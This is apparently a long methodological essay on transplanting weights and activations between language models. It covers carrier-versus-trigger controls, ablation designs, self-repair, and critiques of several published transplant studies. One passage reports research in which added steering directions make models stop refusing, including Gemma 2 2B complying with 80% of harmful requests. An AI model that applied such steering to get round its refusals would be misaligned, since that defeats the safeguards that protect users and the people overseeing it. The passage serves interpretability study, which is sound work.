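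A test at a fixed dose of 16 dimensions gives better evidence about what the transplant carries. The researchers patched in the donor's values averaged over all questions with the same sum, instead of its values for the question being asked. Accuracy was 62.9% with one donor and 60.5% with the other. When they used values from a different question with the same offset but another starting month, accuracy fell to 19.1% and 13.8%, well below the unpatched model's 36.3%. A pure trigger should have worked with values from any question, so these dimensions appear to carry the sum, which the recipient's later layers then turn into a month. Wrong answers that matched the other question's sum would further strengthen the case for a carrier, but the paper reports only accuracy.

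Without rescaling, the random dimensions are a weak control, because even 64 of them contain on average only 1.6% of the squared length of the difference. The low score for the Fourier planes could also mean that donor and recipient differ little there. Most of the improvement still came from outside those planes, so an experimenter who patched only the directions that theory predicted would have wrongly concluded that layer 18 held nothing useful.

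A second task gave a similar result. The model had to break lines of text at a fixed width and missed by an average of 13.5 characters. Patching three dimensions that track the character count reduced the average miss to 12.9 characters, while the donors missed by 4.6 and 7.3.

### Copying blocks one after another

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* increased the amount transplanted in steps of whole blocks. The donor was a 12-block GPT-2-small model trained on children's stories, and the recipients were four models of the same design trained on Python, C, assembly code and machine code. The outcome was a correlation (r) rather than a behaviour, and it measured how well the activations at block 9 could predict people's brain responses to sentences.

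Copying only the first k blocks achieved little. Even with all 12 blocks from the donor, the Python, C and machine-code recipients stayed near r = 0.07, and the assembly recipient fell to −0.01. In another series, the embeddings were copied too. These are the stored vectors that turn each token and its position into the network's first activations. Every recipient then reached the donor's level of 0.114 by the time four blocks had been copied. Copying the embeddings without any blocks did not achieve this.

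The shape of a curve can depend greatly on the order of addition, even when both orders start from the same recipient, end with the same donor and use the same parts. Here, the curve is flat for 12 steps and then jumps if the embeddings are added last, but it finishes rising by the fourth block if they are added first.

Hashes, short codes that change if any parameter changes, confirmed both ends of the dose range: the network with k = 0 was the original recipient, and the one with k = 12 and the donor's embeddings was the donor. Blocks are numbered from 0, so from k = 10 onwards, with the embeddings copied, everything up to the point of measurement comes from the donor. That part of the curve is therefore fixed in advance, and only smaller doses could have given a different result.

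According to the paper, when a transplant without a trained adapter fails, the cause could be either incompatible representations or missing information. In the series with embeddings, the copied blocks worked once they received the kind of input they had learned to use, so their earlier failure was at least partly due to incompatibility. This evidence comes from one donor and one recipient for each type of code.

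### How a small gap became a 300% recovery

In *Beyond Learning*, Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) report a transplant that recovered 300% of the gap between donor and recipient. They copied weight matrices between Phi-3-mini and Phi-3.5-mini, two small language models with matching architectures. They ranked the matrices by how much the typical size of their outputs differed between the models, then copied the top 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128. For each limit on answer length, they used the better-scoring model as the donor and reported the best result from the five transplant sizes.

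The test had 50 mathematics questions, so each is worth two percentage points. The table converts the reported percentages into numbers of correct answers.

| Token limit | Recipient model | Recipient | Donor | Best transplant | Matrices copied | Reported recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Phi-3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 16 | 300% |
| 64 | Phi-3.5 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 16 | 100% |
| 128 | Phi-3.5 | 8 | 15 | 13 | 64 | 71% |
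| 256 | Phi-3.5 | 17 | 17 | 18 | 8 | Undefined |
| 512 | Phi-3 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 100% |

The recipient's score rose from 6% to 12%, and the donor scored 8%. The 300% recovery is therefore a gain of three questions divided by a gap of one. If the donor had solved one more question, the recovery would have been 150%, and if it had solved one fewer, the gap would have been zero and the recovery undefined. Three extra correct answers are too few to support Yoon and colleagues' suggestion that the copied matrices and the recipient's own circuitry worked together to outperform both models.

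Even in the most favourable case, the transplant changed three answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. If it were equally likely to change an answer in either direction, all three changes would be improvements one time in eight. Trying five doses makes such luck more likely. If each dose independently changed three answers, the probability that at least one dose improved all three would be 1 − (7/8)^5, or 49%. For a fair comparison, a sham transplant would also have to be tried at five doses and judged by its best result, but the experiment had no sham.

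The 32-token limit is also a problem because the prompt told the models to solve each question step by step. With 512 tokens, the unmodified Phi-3 solved 18 of the 50 questions, three times as many as the transplanted model solved with 32. A transplant that only made Phi-3 answer sooner could have raised its score without adding any mathematical skill.

The doses also differed in the types of matrices they contained. Of the first 8 matrices copied between the Phi models, 7 came from feed-forward layers, but of the first 64, 39 came from attention layers. A change in score between these doses could therefore come from either the number of matrices or their type. Scores did not rise steadily with the dose, and at the longer limits they often peaked at an intermediate number of matrices, though some of these peaks may be noise because there were so few questions.

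The 128-token result is more credible because the transplant closed five questions of a seven-question gap, but it is also the best result from five doses. The researchers could have chosen the dose on some of the benchmark's 500 questions and measured its effect on the rest. They would still have needed a donor that was clearly better than the recipient. When two models each solve about 10% of 500 questions and their errors are unrelated, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.9 points, almost as large as the two-point gap on which the 300% is based.

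## Ablating the recipient's own circuitry after the transplant

Yoon and colleagues suggested that the matrices they copied had worked together with the recipient's own circuitry. An experimenter can test this by ablating that circuitry and running the transplant again. The circuit to ablate is the set of attention heads, neurons or connections that the recipient would use to produce the behaviour by itself. The behaviour should disappear if the transplant triggers this circuit, but survive if the transplanted part produces the behaviour itself.

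### The two-by-two design

An ablation can also lower the score just by damaging the recipient, so the experimenter needs four scores. Write Y(t, a) for the recipient's score, where t is 1 with the transplant and 0 without it, and a is 1 with the ablation and 0 without it. The interaction is the transplant's gain in the intact recipient minus its gain in the ablated one:

I = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] − [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)].

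The table gives invented scores, in percent, for a new recipient on multiplication problems. The random ablation removes as many heads as the circuit ablation.

| Ablation | No transplant | Transplant | Gain from transplant | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 65 | 60 | – |
| Recipient's multiplication circuit | 4 | 12 | 8 | 60 − 8 = 52 |
| Random heads | 5 | 58 | 53 | 60 − 53 = 7 |

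Ablating the recipient's own circuit removes 52 of the 60 points that the transplant added, while ablating random heads removes 7. About 45 points of the drop therefore depend on which heads the experimenter ablates.

With 200 questions and independent errors, each of these interactions has a standard error of about 5 points, so the 7-point interaction could be chance. Using the same questions for all four scores usually reduces the error. One random set of heads is also too few, so the experimenter should draw many sets from the same layers as the circuit, compute an interaction for each and rank the circuit's interaction among them, as with sham transplants. Many heads contribute so little that removing them changes almost nothing, so the random sets should include some whose ablation changes the model's output on unrelated text as much as ablating the circuit does.

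### Floor effects and the choice of scale

This recipient scores only 5% before the transplant, so an ablation can lower its score by at most 5 points then, but by up to 65 points afterwards. If the experimenter destroys its ability to print digits, it scores 0 with or without the transplant, and the interaction is 60 points, larger than for the multiplication circuit. When the recipient starts near the floor, the interaction is almost the same as the drop in the transplanted recipient's score, so general damage produces the largest interaction.

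A better baseline is the recipient with a prompt that brings out the behaviour. Suppose worked examples raise the recipient's multiplication score to 40% without a transplant, and ablating the circuit lowers it to 6%. The circuit then supports the behaviour without the donor, as the trigger reading requires. If the prompted recipient stays at 40% after the ablation, the experimenter has ablated the wrong parts or too few. If no prompt raises the recipient above 5%, there is little reason to think it has a multiplication circuit to ablate.

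The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose an ablation divides the odds of a right answer by five, with or without the transplant. The score then falls from 5% to about 1% without the transplant, and from 65% to about 27% with it. The transplant's effect shrinks from 60 percentage points to 26, an interaction of 34 points, but the interaction is zero in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds). The pattern in the table's invented results holds on both scales, since the log-odds interactions are 2.4 for the circuit and 0.3 for the random heads.

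The experimenter should choose either percentage points or log-odds as the main scale before seeing any scores, and report the other too. Percentage points measure how much the ablation lowers the share of right answers, while log-odds show whether it lowers the odds of a right answer by a larger factor after the transplant than before. When accuracy is near zero, a continuous score such as the log-probability of the right answer can also reveal losses that a count of right answers misses.

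### Three kinds of dependence

A copied layer that computes whole products still depends on the recipient's ability to read the digits and print the result. A layer that computes only partial products also depends on the recipient's ability to add, which the recipient uses for many other tasks. Ablating an ability the layer depends on would stop the recipient from multiplying, even though the layer carries all or part of the multiplication. A large interaction therefore favours the trigger interpretation only if the ablated circuit is specific to multiplication.

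The experimenter can distinguish these cases by scoring the same ablation on other behaviours and by making the matching ablation in the donor.

| What the ablation removes | Translation | Addition | Donor's multiplication | Reading it favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery that every behaviour needs | Falls | Falls | Falls | None |
| Addition, shared by several behaviours | Unchanged | Falls | Falls if the donor adds in the same way | None or mixed |
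| A circuit specific to multiplication | Unchanged | Unchanged | Depends on the donor's method | Trigger |

The other behaviours should include some that share steps with multiplication and some that share only its format, such as copying a long number. The recipient should score well above the floor on all of them before the ablation, or the ablation will seem harmless even if it does damage.

The matching ablation removes the heads at the same layers and positions from the donor, which makes sense only if the two networks descend from the same base model. If the donor can still multiply, its method doesn't need those heads. The recipient does need them after the transplant, so it probably multiplies by its own method, which supports the view that the transplanted component triggers the behaviour rather than carrying it.

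If the donor also fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the heads may read digits in both networks, or the donor's fine-tuning may have added only a trigger for a circuit that both networks inherited. Such inheritance is plausible, since Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuned models still tracked objects in boxes with the base model's heads. The scores on translation and addition help distinguish between the two explanations.

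Even a circuit specific to multiplication may perform only one step of it, such as lining up the partial products, and the transplanted layer could supply the other steps. The prompted recipient is a useful control here too, because if it multiplies well without the donor, it must be able to perform every step.

### Full dependence on the recipient without a pure trigger

A transplant can depend completely on the recipient and still supply content that determines the answer. The preprint *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) demonstrates this in a language model with 6.9 million parameters. Its modules exchange messages only through a shared channel called the workspace. One module reads who holds each object, and another reads where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the location module needs the holder's name from the other module.

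In He and Wu's experiment, the donor and recipient are the same model reading different inputs. The recipient reads that Jeff has the football and is in the room, and that Bill is in the hospital. The donor reads that Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They replaced one message in the recipient with the donor's. If the recipient ignores the message, it should answer "room". If it passes on the donor's answer, it should say "kitchen". If it takes Bill's name from the message and uses its own information about where Bill is, it should say "hospital".

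In four models with relatively little training, the transplant produced this last kind of answer in 1,365 of 2,048 cases, compared with 227 by accident without it. He and Wu then kept the donor's message but reset the location module's queries, the numbers that determine which record it reads, to their original values. All 2,048 outputs returned to what they had been before the transplant.

Four models with more training gave clearer results. The table shows how many of their 2,048 answers combined the donor's message with the recipient's records.

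| Message | Recipient's original queries | Queries caused by the transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's own | 9 | 1,990 |
| Donor's | 9 | 1,990 |

This is also a two-by-two design, but it crosses the message with the queries. The interaction is zero because the changed queries produce the whole effect with either message. The experiment needs both the reset and the insertion, because if the answer had also required the donor's message, resetting the queries would still have abolished the effect, but inserting the changed queries alone would not have reproduced it. Random changes to the queries, equal in size to the reset, left 93–97% of the effect.

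The transplant therefore works entirely through the recipient's lookup, but its content still matters. He and Wu took a message from another donor, in which a third person held the football, and inserted only the queries that this message caused. The recipient gave that person's location in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 without the intervention. This is a mixed case, in which the donor supplies the name and the recipient supplies the location. An experimenter who had run only the ablation would have seen a large interaction and could have mistaken the message for a trigger.

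He and Wu also trained two models of a closely related design that differed from each other only in their training data. One learned to work out the answer before sending the message. After a transplant, it gave the donor's answer in 511 of 512 cases, and resetting the queries undid none of the changes. The other learned to use the recipient's records, and resetting the queries undid every change. An ordinary patch from a donor whose answer matched the one in the recipient's records changed every output in both models, so it could not distinguish them.

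The same approach worked in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pre-trained transformer, on a task where the model names an owner and then looks up that person's locker code. Transplanting the representation of another name raised the number of answers that combined that name with the recipient's table from 12 to 71 of 128. Resetting where the model attended in its later layers undid 71 of the 72 changed answers, while random changes of matched size undid 12.

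### Finding the circuit to ablate

The experimenter should look for the circuit in the unmodified recipient, while a prompt or a trained constant vector makes it perform the behaviour. A search in the transplanted recipient would also find the parts that use the transplanted layer's output, and ablating those would stop the behaviour whether the transplant carries it or triggers it. To find the circuit, the experimenter should patch activations between a run where the behaviour appears and one where it doesn't, rank components by their effect, ablate the highest-ranked set, and then check on new questions that the prompted behaviour has disappeared.

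Testing every connection separately takes too long in a large model, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, used this method to trace how an added direction makes a model refuse requests or stop refusing them. They studied three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For a connection from component u to component v, they estimated

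effect ≈ (u − u*) · (average gradient of m with respect to v).

Here u and u* are the sending component's outputs with and without the added direction. The measure m is the raw score for the next word that is most likely with steering minus the raw score for the one that is most likely without it. Cheng and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten strengths of the direction, up to full strength, and repeated the calculation for each word of the response where the steered and unsteered models disagreed.

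They built a circuit from the highest-ranked connections and reset all other connections to their unsteered values. Circuits containing 8–11% of the connections recovered 85% of the steering effect. The connections outside the circuit recovered almost none of it, and random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10%. The random baseline matters because a large circuit might recover much of the effect whichever connections it contained.

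Cheng and colleagues also compared directions from three methods in two of the models. The directions had pairwise cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the circuits found with them overlapped heavily. When two circuits were compared, the larger contained about 90% or more of the smaller one's connections. A circuit found with one direction also worked for the others. We would expect this if the directions all trigger the same refusal mechanism in the recipient.

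Resetting a connection removes only the added direction's influence and leaves the connection's normal function intact, so the experiment only partly tests whether the direction triggers the behaviour rather than carrying it. The experiment shows which route the influence takes, but not whether the behaviour depends on the recipient's usual refusal circuit. Testing that would require ablating the circuit itself and measuring refusals with and without the added direction.

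An attention head determines which words to read (its attention pattern) and what information to pass on from them, and an experimenter who ablates only one of these could miss the circuit. In Gemma 2 2B, the added direction made the model comply with 80% of harmful requests. Freezing all heads' attention patterns at their unsteered values reduced this only to 74%, but freezing the information they passed on reduced it to 6%. He and Wu found the opposite in Qwen's locker-code task, where the effect depended mainly on the attention patterns.

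The search can also miss pathways the recipient doesn't normally use, like the one behind the subspace illusion. Ablating the normal circuit would then leave the behaviour intact even if the transplanted part computes nothing.

### Choosing what to put in the circuit's place

An ablation has to replace the circuit's output with something, and the replacement can affect the result.

| Replacement | What it removes | How it can mislead |
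|---|---|---|
| Zero | The whole output | Later layers receive values unlike any they normally receive |
| Mean over many inputs | Everything specific to the current input | The circuit's constant contribution remains |
| Output from a randomly chosen other input | The right information for this input | The wrong information may actively mislead later layers |

The mean used for ablation should come from the recipient without the transplant, and both ablated conditions should use the same mean. A mean computed in the transplanted recipient includes the transplant's average effect on the circuit. If the transplant works by raising a head's output by a constant amount, for example, replacing that output with the transplanted mean would leave the trigger's effect in place.

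He and Wu compared all three replacements for the workspace messages in the models with less training. These models answered 332–404 of 512 questions correctly when the location and ownership modules had to cooperate. Their scores fell to 117–140 with zeros, 115–131 with means and an average of 108–120 with messages from other inputs. On questions that one module could answer alone, zeros and means changed the score by at most 17 answers, while messages from other inputs lowered it by 8 to 76. Messages from other inputs evidently did harm beyond removing the original messages. A sensible minimum is to use two kinds of replacement, average several random draws when resampling, and investigate if the resulting interactions disagree.

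### When the network compensates for the ablation

A behaviour can survive the ablation of a circuit it depends on because other parts of the network compensate, an effect researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found self-repair after ablating single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, though it was imperfect and variable.

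Normalization can account for part of the repair. Before computing its output, a transformer normalizes the residual stream, roughly by dividing it by its length. Suppose the length is 10 and two circuits each add 4 units in favour of the right answer, so together they contribute 8/10 = 0.8. Ablating one circuit removes 4 units. If this also shortens the stream to 8, the other circuit now contributes 4/8 = 0.5 instead of 4/10 = 0.4. Normalization has therefore offset a quarter of the 0.4 drop that the ablation would otherwise have caused. Other heads and neurons can also change their output in response to the ablation.

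Self-repair can make a transplanted component that only triggers a behaviour appear to carry it. If a backup circuit takes over multiplication when the recipient's main circuit is ablated, the recipient's score might fall only from 65% to 58%, no more than after a random ablation. The experimenter can ablate the main circuit twice, once with all later layers frozen at their activations from before the ablation and once with those layers free to respond. If the score falls less in the second case, the difference measures how much the later layers compensated. Ablating the main circuit and its likely backups together is a fairer test of whether the behaviour depends on the recipient's own circuitry.

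He and Wu built an example with two known routes. They added a second connection between the modules and trained two models with the workspace switched off for half of the examples. The table shows how many of 512 answers were correct when they replaced the messages with zeros.

| Route removed | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 364 | 363 |
| Workspace | 342 | 357 |
| Second connection | 363 | 366 |
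| Both | 120 | 147 |

The models lost at most 22 answers when either route alone was removed, but 244 and 216 when both were. They had learned to work with zeros in the workspace, so replacing its contents with zeros was a particularly poor test. When He and Wu instead replaced the contents of the workspace alone with messages from other inputs, the models lost 96 and 84 answers. Transplanting a donor's message into the workspace also changed 76 and 134 answers as predicted, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. The models were therefore using the workspace, even though they could do almost as well without it.

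A weak effect can also mean that the experimenter has found only part of the circuit. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (ICML 2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues added directions for irrelevant topics to Llama-3.3-70B's activations while it answered questions. With a direction for body positions, for example, the model began its answer to a probability question by writing about standing and sitting, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. Such restarts occurred in 7.4% of steered responses and in none of 7,892 unsteered ones.

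A direction for body positions is unlikely to contain instructions for restarting an answer. The unsteered model also corrected itself 7–13.5% of the time when McKenzie and colleagues made it continue an off-topic answer. The added directions therefore almost certainly triggered an ability that the model already had. The researchers then ablated 26 features that responded differently to on-topic and off-topic answers. Restarts fell from 7.4% to 5.5%, so most of the behaviour survived even in this fairly clear case of triggering. Ablating random features did not reduce restarts. If the ablation causes no restarts without steering, the interaction between steering and ablation is 1.9 percentage points, or about a quarter of the effect.

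A small interaction is therefore weak evidence that the transplant carries the behaviour, unless the same ablation stops the recipient from performing the behaviour when prompted. If the ablation stops the prompted behaviour but not the transplanted one, the transplant probably doesn't work through that circuit. If it stops neither, the ablation was ineffective and the test is uninformative.

### Effects that belong to the hybrid

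The two-by-two design assumes that the transplanted recipient is otherwise as robust as the original, but combining parts of two networks can produce behaviour that neither network shows. In the manuscript *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of another. The models judged whether German textbook summaries came from a human or an AI. Laubrock scored their sensitivity, which is 0 at chance and negative if a model tends to rank the texts the wrong way round.

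The base version of Apertus, a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, scored +0.43, and its fine-tuned version scored −0.04. A hybrid with the first eight layers from the fine-tuned version and the rest from the base scored −0.50, worse than either parent. A second hybrid, with only the first layer from the fine-tuned version, scored +0.73, better than either parent. With the base version as the recipient, the recovery fractions are 1.98 for the first hybrid and −0.64 for the second, although neither reproduces the behaviour of the fine-tuned donor.

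On these summaries, 6 of 18 Apertus hybrids and 4 of 18 hybrids of another model, OLMo 2, fell reliably outside their parents' range. When the same models judged whether factual statements were true, only 1 of 28 hybrids did. Combining layers therefore doesn't always disrupt a model's judgments. But both parents were well above chance on the factual statements and close to it on most of the summaries, where small disturbances can easily change the ranking. Laubrock points out that the right control, a judgment near chance that fine-tuning had left unchanged, is missing.

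A hybrid may also tolerate further damage less well than either parent. An ablation could then stop it from multiplying even if it never used the ablated circuit to multiply. To check for this, the experimenter should also compute the interaction on unrelated behaviours. Suppose the recipient scores 60% on general knowledge, 58% with the transplant, 57% with the ablation and 40% with both. The interaction is (58 − 60) − (40 − 57) = 15 points. The ablation lowers the original recipient's score by 3 points but the hybrid's by 18, so part of the loss in multiplication may come from the same fragility.

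Repeating the ablation in recipients with sham transplants, or with layers from negative donors, shows whether this fragility is common to hybrids. These recipients should also score well above the floor on the unrelated behaviours before the ablation, or their scores will have too little room to fall.

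## One published transplant examined control by control

The seven controls usually give different results for carrier, trigger and mixed cases. The table shows the expected result for each case when the control works as intended.

| Control | Carrier | Trigger | Mixed case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's latent capacity | No prompt or trained vector moves the recipient far from its baseline | A simple intervention does about as well as the transplant | A simple intervention gives part of the gain |
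| Matched sham | Fails | Works if any disturbance is enough, fails if the trigger is specific | Fails or gives part of the gain |
| Random subspace or direction | Fails | Usually fails, but an unrelated direction may work | Fails or gives part of the gain |
| Negative donor | Does no better than a sham | Works unless only the real donor has the trigger | Gives part of the gain |
| Donor-specific signature | Appears in the recipient | Does not appear | Appears only in the steps the transplant supplies |
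| Dose | Score levels off near the donor's | Score levels off at the recipient's own ceiling | Score levels off between the two |
| Ablating the recipient's circuit | Behaviour survives | Behaviour disappears | Behaviour weakens or disappears, although the transplant's content still affects the answer |

The November 2026 preprint *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* is a useful case to judge by this table because its authors ran many comparisons and published most of the scores.

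### Design and gains

Lee, Yu and colleagues used six sets of related models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Each set had a base model, an instruction-tuned recipient and a reasoning-trained donor. The Qwen and Llama donors had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, while the Ministral donors had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

The researchers chose which layers to copy without looking at the scores after transplantation. They recorded activations at 11 places in every layer while the models read mathematics problems, and measured how similar each pair of places was. They used a method from brain imaging to reduce these similarities to one coordinate per layer. They selected the longest run of layers whose coordinate differed between base model and donor by at least 70% of the largest difference. For Llama they raised this threshold to 85%, because 70% would have selected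 15 of its 32 layers. They copied all the donor's weights in the selected layers into the recipient and did no further training.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the transplant. MATH-87 is the set of 87 problems used to choose the layers. AIME is an American competition for strong school students, and this test uses 30 problems from each year. Layer numbers start at 0.

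| Recipient | Layers copied | MATH-87 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 16–24 of 26 | 78.9 → 82.8 | 26.7 → 35.8 | 13.1 → 25.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 12–18 of 28 | 78.2 → 78.9 | 11.9 → 17.5 | 10.0 → 17.5 |
| Ministral 8B | 25–31 of 34 | 83.1 → 83.9 | 35.6 → 43.1 | 27.2 → 29.7 |
| Llama 8B | 15–22 of 32 | 41.0 → 47.9 | 5.0 → 3.1 | 0.8 → 1.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 25–31 of 48 | 74.3 → 78.2 | 14.2 → 19.4 | 13.3 → 17.2 |
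| Ministral 14B | 16–21 of 40 | 86.2 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 47.5 | 31.4 → 35.6 |
| Average gain | | +3.2 | +4.2 | +5.1 |

If we treat the six recipients as a sample of models, the 95% intervals for the average gains are 0.8 to 5.6, −0.5 to 8.8 and 0.9 to 9.3 points. The paper's own intervals measure only how much the results vary across three runs of the same models on the same problems.

Lee and colleagues also tested on 413 problems that they had not used to choose the layers, with one answer per problem. The recovery fractions in the last column are calculated from their scores.

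| Recipient | Alone | With transplant | Donor | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 85.5 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 1.29 |
| Qwen 7B | 83.5 | 85.5 | 93.0 | 0.21 |
| Ministral 8B | 89.6 | 90.3 | 86.2 | −0.21 |
| Llama 8B | 50.1 | 53.8 | 86.0 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 14B | 80.4 | 82.6 | 93.7 | 0.17 |
| Ministral 14B | 92.0 | 91.0 | 90.6 | 0.71 |

The recovery fraction is meaningless for the Ministral models, because donor and recipient score almost the same. Ministral 14B has a recovery fraction of 0.71 even though the transplant made it slightly worse. In the other three sets, the donor is clearly better, and the transplant recovers only 10–21% of the gap.

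### Layers from other positions

To test whether location matters, Lee and colleagues also copied donor blocks of the same width at other positions, for a total of 85 positions including the chosen ones. The chosen layers usually did better than the average of the others, but the interval for the difference excluded zero in only 8 of 18 combinations of recipient and test. Each recipient had only 8 to 20 alternative positions, so the lowest possible permutation p-value ranged from 1/21 to 1/9, depending on the recipient. A stronger test, which needs no new runs, would pick one position at random in each recipient, average the gains across the six recipients, repeat this many times, and rank the average gain from the chosen positions among the results.

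The chosen layers also did better than equally wide blocks selected by two other criteria. They scored an average of 7.1 points higher than the blocks whose weights had changed most, winning all 18 comparisons, and 4.9 points higher than the blocks whose similarity to other layers had changed most. However, four of the six blocks with the largest weight changes start at layer 0 or 1, where transplants tend to do harm. In Ministral 3B, for example, copying layers 0–8 lowered the MATH-87 score from 78.9% to 66.7%. The chosen layers may therefore have scored higher partly because they did less damage.

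Copying other layers can work about as well as copying the chosen ones. The same selection method, applied to activations on Wikipedia text, picked layers 26–35 in Ministral 14B, none of which were in the original block. Copying these gave 88.5%, 50.0% and 35.3% on the three tests, compared with 89.3%, 47.5% and 35.6% for the original block. The method worked less well when applied to activations on harder problems, from AIME 2025. The layers it chose then beat randomly placed blocks in only one of the six recipients.

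These comparisons show that, in most recipients, the effect depends on location. They can't show whether the transplanted block carries the behaviour or triggers it, because every block contained donor weights and none was matched for how much it disturbed the recipient.

### Overlap as a dose

Lee and colleagues grouped the blocks by how many of the chosen layers each block contained. The table shows the number of problems a transplant fixed minus the number it broke, averaged over the six recipients.

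| Share of chosen layers in the block | MATH-87 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5.0 | −1.7 | −0.1 |
| Less than half | −1.0 | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| At least half | +1.6 | +0.8 | +1.4 |
| All | +2.8 | +1.6 | +2.0 |

The averages rise steadily, but individual recipients differ. On MATH-87, Ministral 8B did best with blocks that contained fewer than half of the chosen layers.

Overlap is also an imperfect measure of dose. Every block in a recipient has the same width, so a block with fewer of the chosen layers has more of the other layers, which may be harmful. A proper dose curve would copy one, two, four and then all of the chosen layers and leave the rest of the recipient unchanged. It would also need a ceiling for comparison, which the experiment did not measure.

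### Longer answers as a cheap trigger

Reasoning models write long solutions, so a transplant might help simply by making the recipient write more. To test this, Lee and colleagues added the word "Wait" whenever the unmodified recipient stopped before a target length, and let it continue. They set two target lengths for each recipient and test, based on how long the answers were after the transplant. They left out Qwen 7B because it produced unrelated text when forced to continue. The table shows the average change in percentage points for the other five recipients.

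| Intervention | MATH-87 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to the shorter target | +0.6 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Forced to the longer target | −1.3 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| Transplant | +4.0 | +6.6 | +4.8 |

Length alone therefore doesn't explain the average gain. But adding "Wait" is only one simple trigger, and it doesn't make a model choose a better method or check its work well. The researchers did not report a prompt search or a trained constant vector. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) applied the constant-vector test to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the six recipients here, using up to 12,000 mathematics problems for training. Later results from Sinii and colleagues show that this model has a latent capacity that the transplant could trigger.

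The forced-length experiment also repeated the original transplants, and some results changed. In Ministral 14B, the transplant lowered the AIME 2024 score by 0.6 points in the main experiment but raised it by 6.9 in the repeat, where the instruction was in a different part of the prompt. The unmodified Ministral 3B scored 13.1% on AIME 2025 in the main experiment and 20.3% in the repeat, although its prompt had the same layout both times. The gain from the transplant fell from 11.9 points to 6.9. The intervals for the two baseline scores don't overlap, so intervals based on three runs probably understate the uncertainty.

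### Problems the recipient could already solve

After a transplant of the chosen layers, the recipients still solved 91.9% of the problems they had solved before, compared with 82.2% after transplants of blocks containing none of those layers. This is good evidence that the chosen layers interfere less with the recipient. Low interference is useful in practice, but it doesn't show whether the layers are a trigger, a carrier or a mixed case.

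The figures also lack a needed baseline, because a model that samples its answers doesn't solve the same problems every time. Suppose a recipient always solves 70 of 100 problems, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the last 10. On average it solves 80 in one run. In a second run, with no transplant, it solves about 75 of those 80 again (94% retained) and 5 of the 20 it had missed (25% recovered). On MATH-87, the transplanted recipients retained 82–96% and recovered 24–44%, so much of the apparent change could be ordinary variation. Comparing the three runs of each unmodified recipient would give the right baseline without any new runs.

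### Similarity to the donor

If the copied layers carry the donor's way of solving problems, the recipient should behave more like the donor. Lee and colleagues ran each donor's solutions through the recipient with and without the transplant, and measured how far its next-word probabilities were from the donor's. With KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over all the words, the similarity score is

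1 − KL(donor, transplanted recipient) / KL(donor, recipient).

A score of 0 means the transplant brought the recipient no closer to the donor, and 1 means the two match. The score was about 0.70 in Qwen 7B, 0.35 in Qwen 14B, 0.25 in Llama 8B and 0.14 in Ministral 3B. It was negative in the two larger Ministral models, which moved away from their donors. Ministral 8B gained 7.5 points on AIME 2024 with a score of −0.32.

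A high score also does not show that skill has moved. In Qwen 7B, blocks with none of the chosen layers scored 0.43 but on average broke more MATH-87 problems than they fixed.

Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared wording. The researchers took each donor's most common wrong answer on AIME problems where the recipient usually answered differently, and counted how often the recipient gave it. Only Qwen 7B showed an increase of more than three percentage points. On AIME 2024, it gave the donor's wrong answer in 8 of 96 responses with the transplant and 2 of 96 without it. On AIME 2025, the counts were 10 and 3 of 156. This is the closest the paper comes to showing a donor-specific effect, but it involves only 21 problems. The donor's mistakes may also be common ones, so the test also needs to compare how often the recipient gives other donors' wrong answers.

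Another test measured whether each recipient improved most on the problems that its own donor solved most reliably. The correlation with its own donor was higher than the average correlation with the other five donors in only 2 of 12 cases. A component that only triggers the behaviour would produce this result, but so would one that carries it if the same problems are easy for all the donors. Three of the donors also learned from the same teacher. A crossed design would be a better test.

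### Problems the donor failed

Gains on problems the donor can't solve would suggest that the recipient supplies part of the skill. The table gives the average gain on AIME problems that the recipient usually got wrong, weighted by the number of problems. A problem counts once for each recipient that failed it.

| Donors | Problems the donor solved | Problems the donor failed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama | +5.0 points (87 problems) | +0.7 points (68 problems) |
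| Ministral | +26.1 points (8 problems) | +4.0 points (91 problems) |

The Qwen and Llama recipients improved almost only on problems their donors solved, as we would expect if the transplanted component carried the behaviour. But these may have been the easier problems, where a trigger would also help most. Selecting problems that the recipient had failed also makes improvement more likely, because even an unmodified recipient would do slightly better on them in another run.

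Most of the gains in the Ministral result came on problems the donor failed, which suggests a trigger or mixed case, but the donors may have scored below their ability. Lee and colleagues' figures imply that the 3B and 8B donors solved at most 14 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, or 47%. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 77.5% and 86.0% for the same models. It labels these scores pass@16, but 77.5% of 30 problems is not a whole number, so that score may be an average over 16 attempts.

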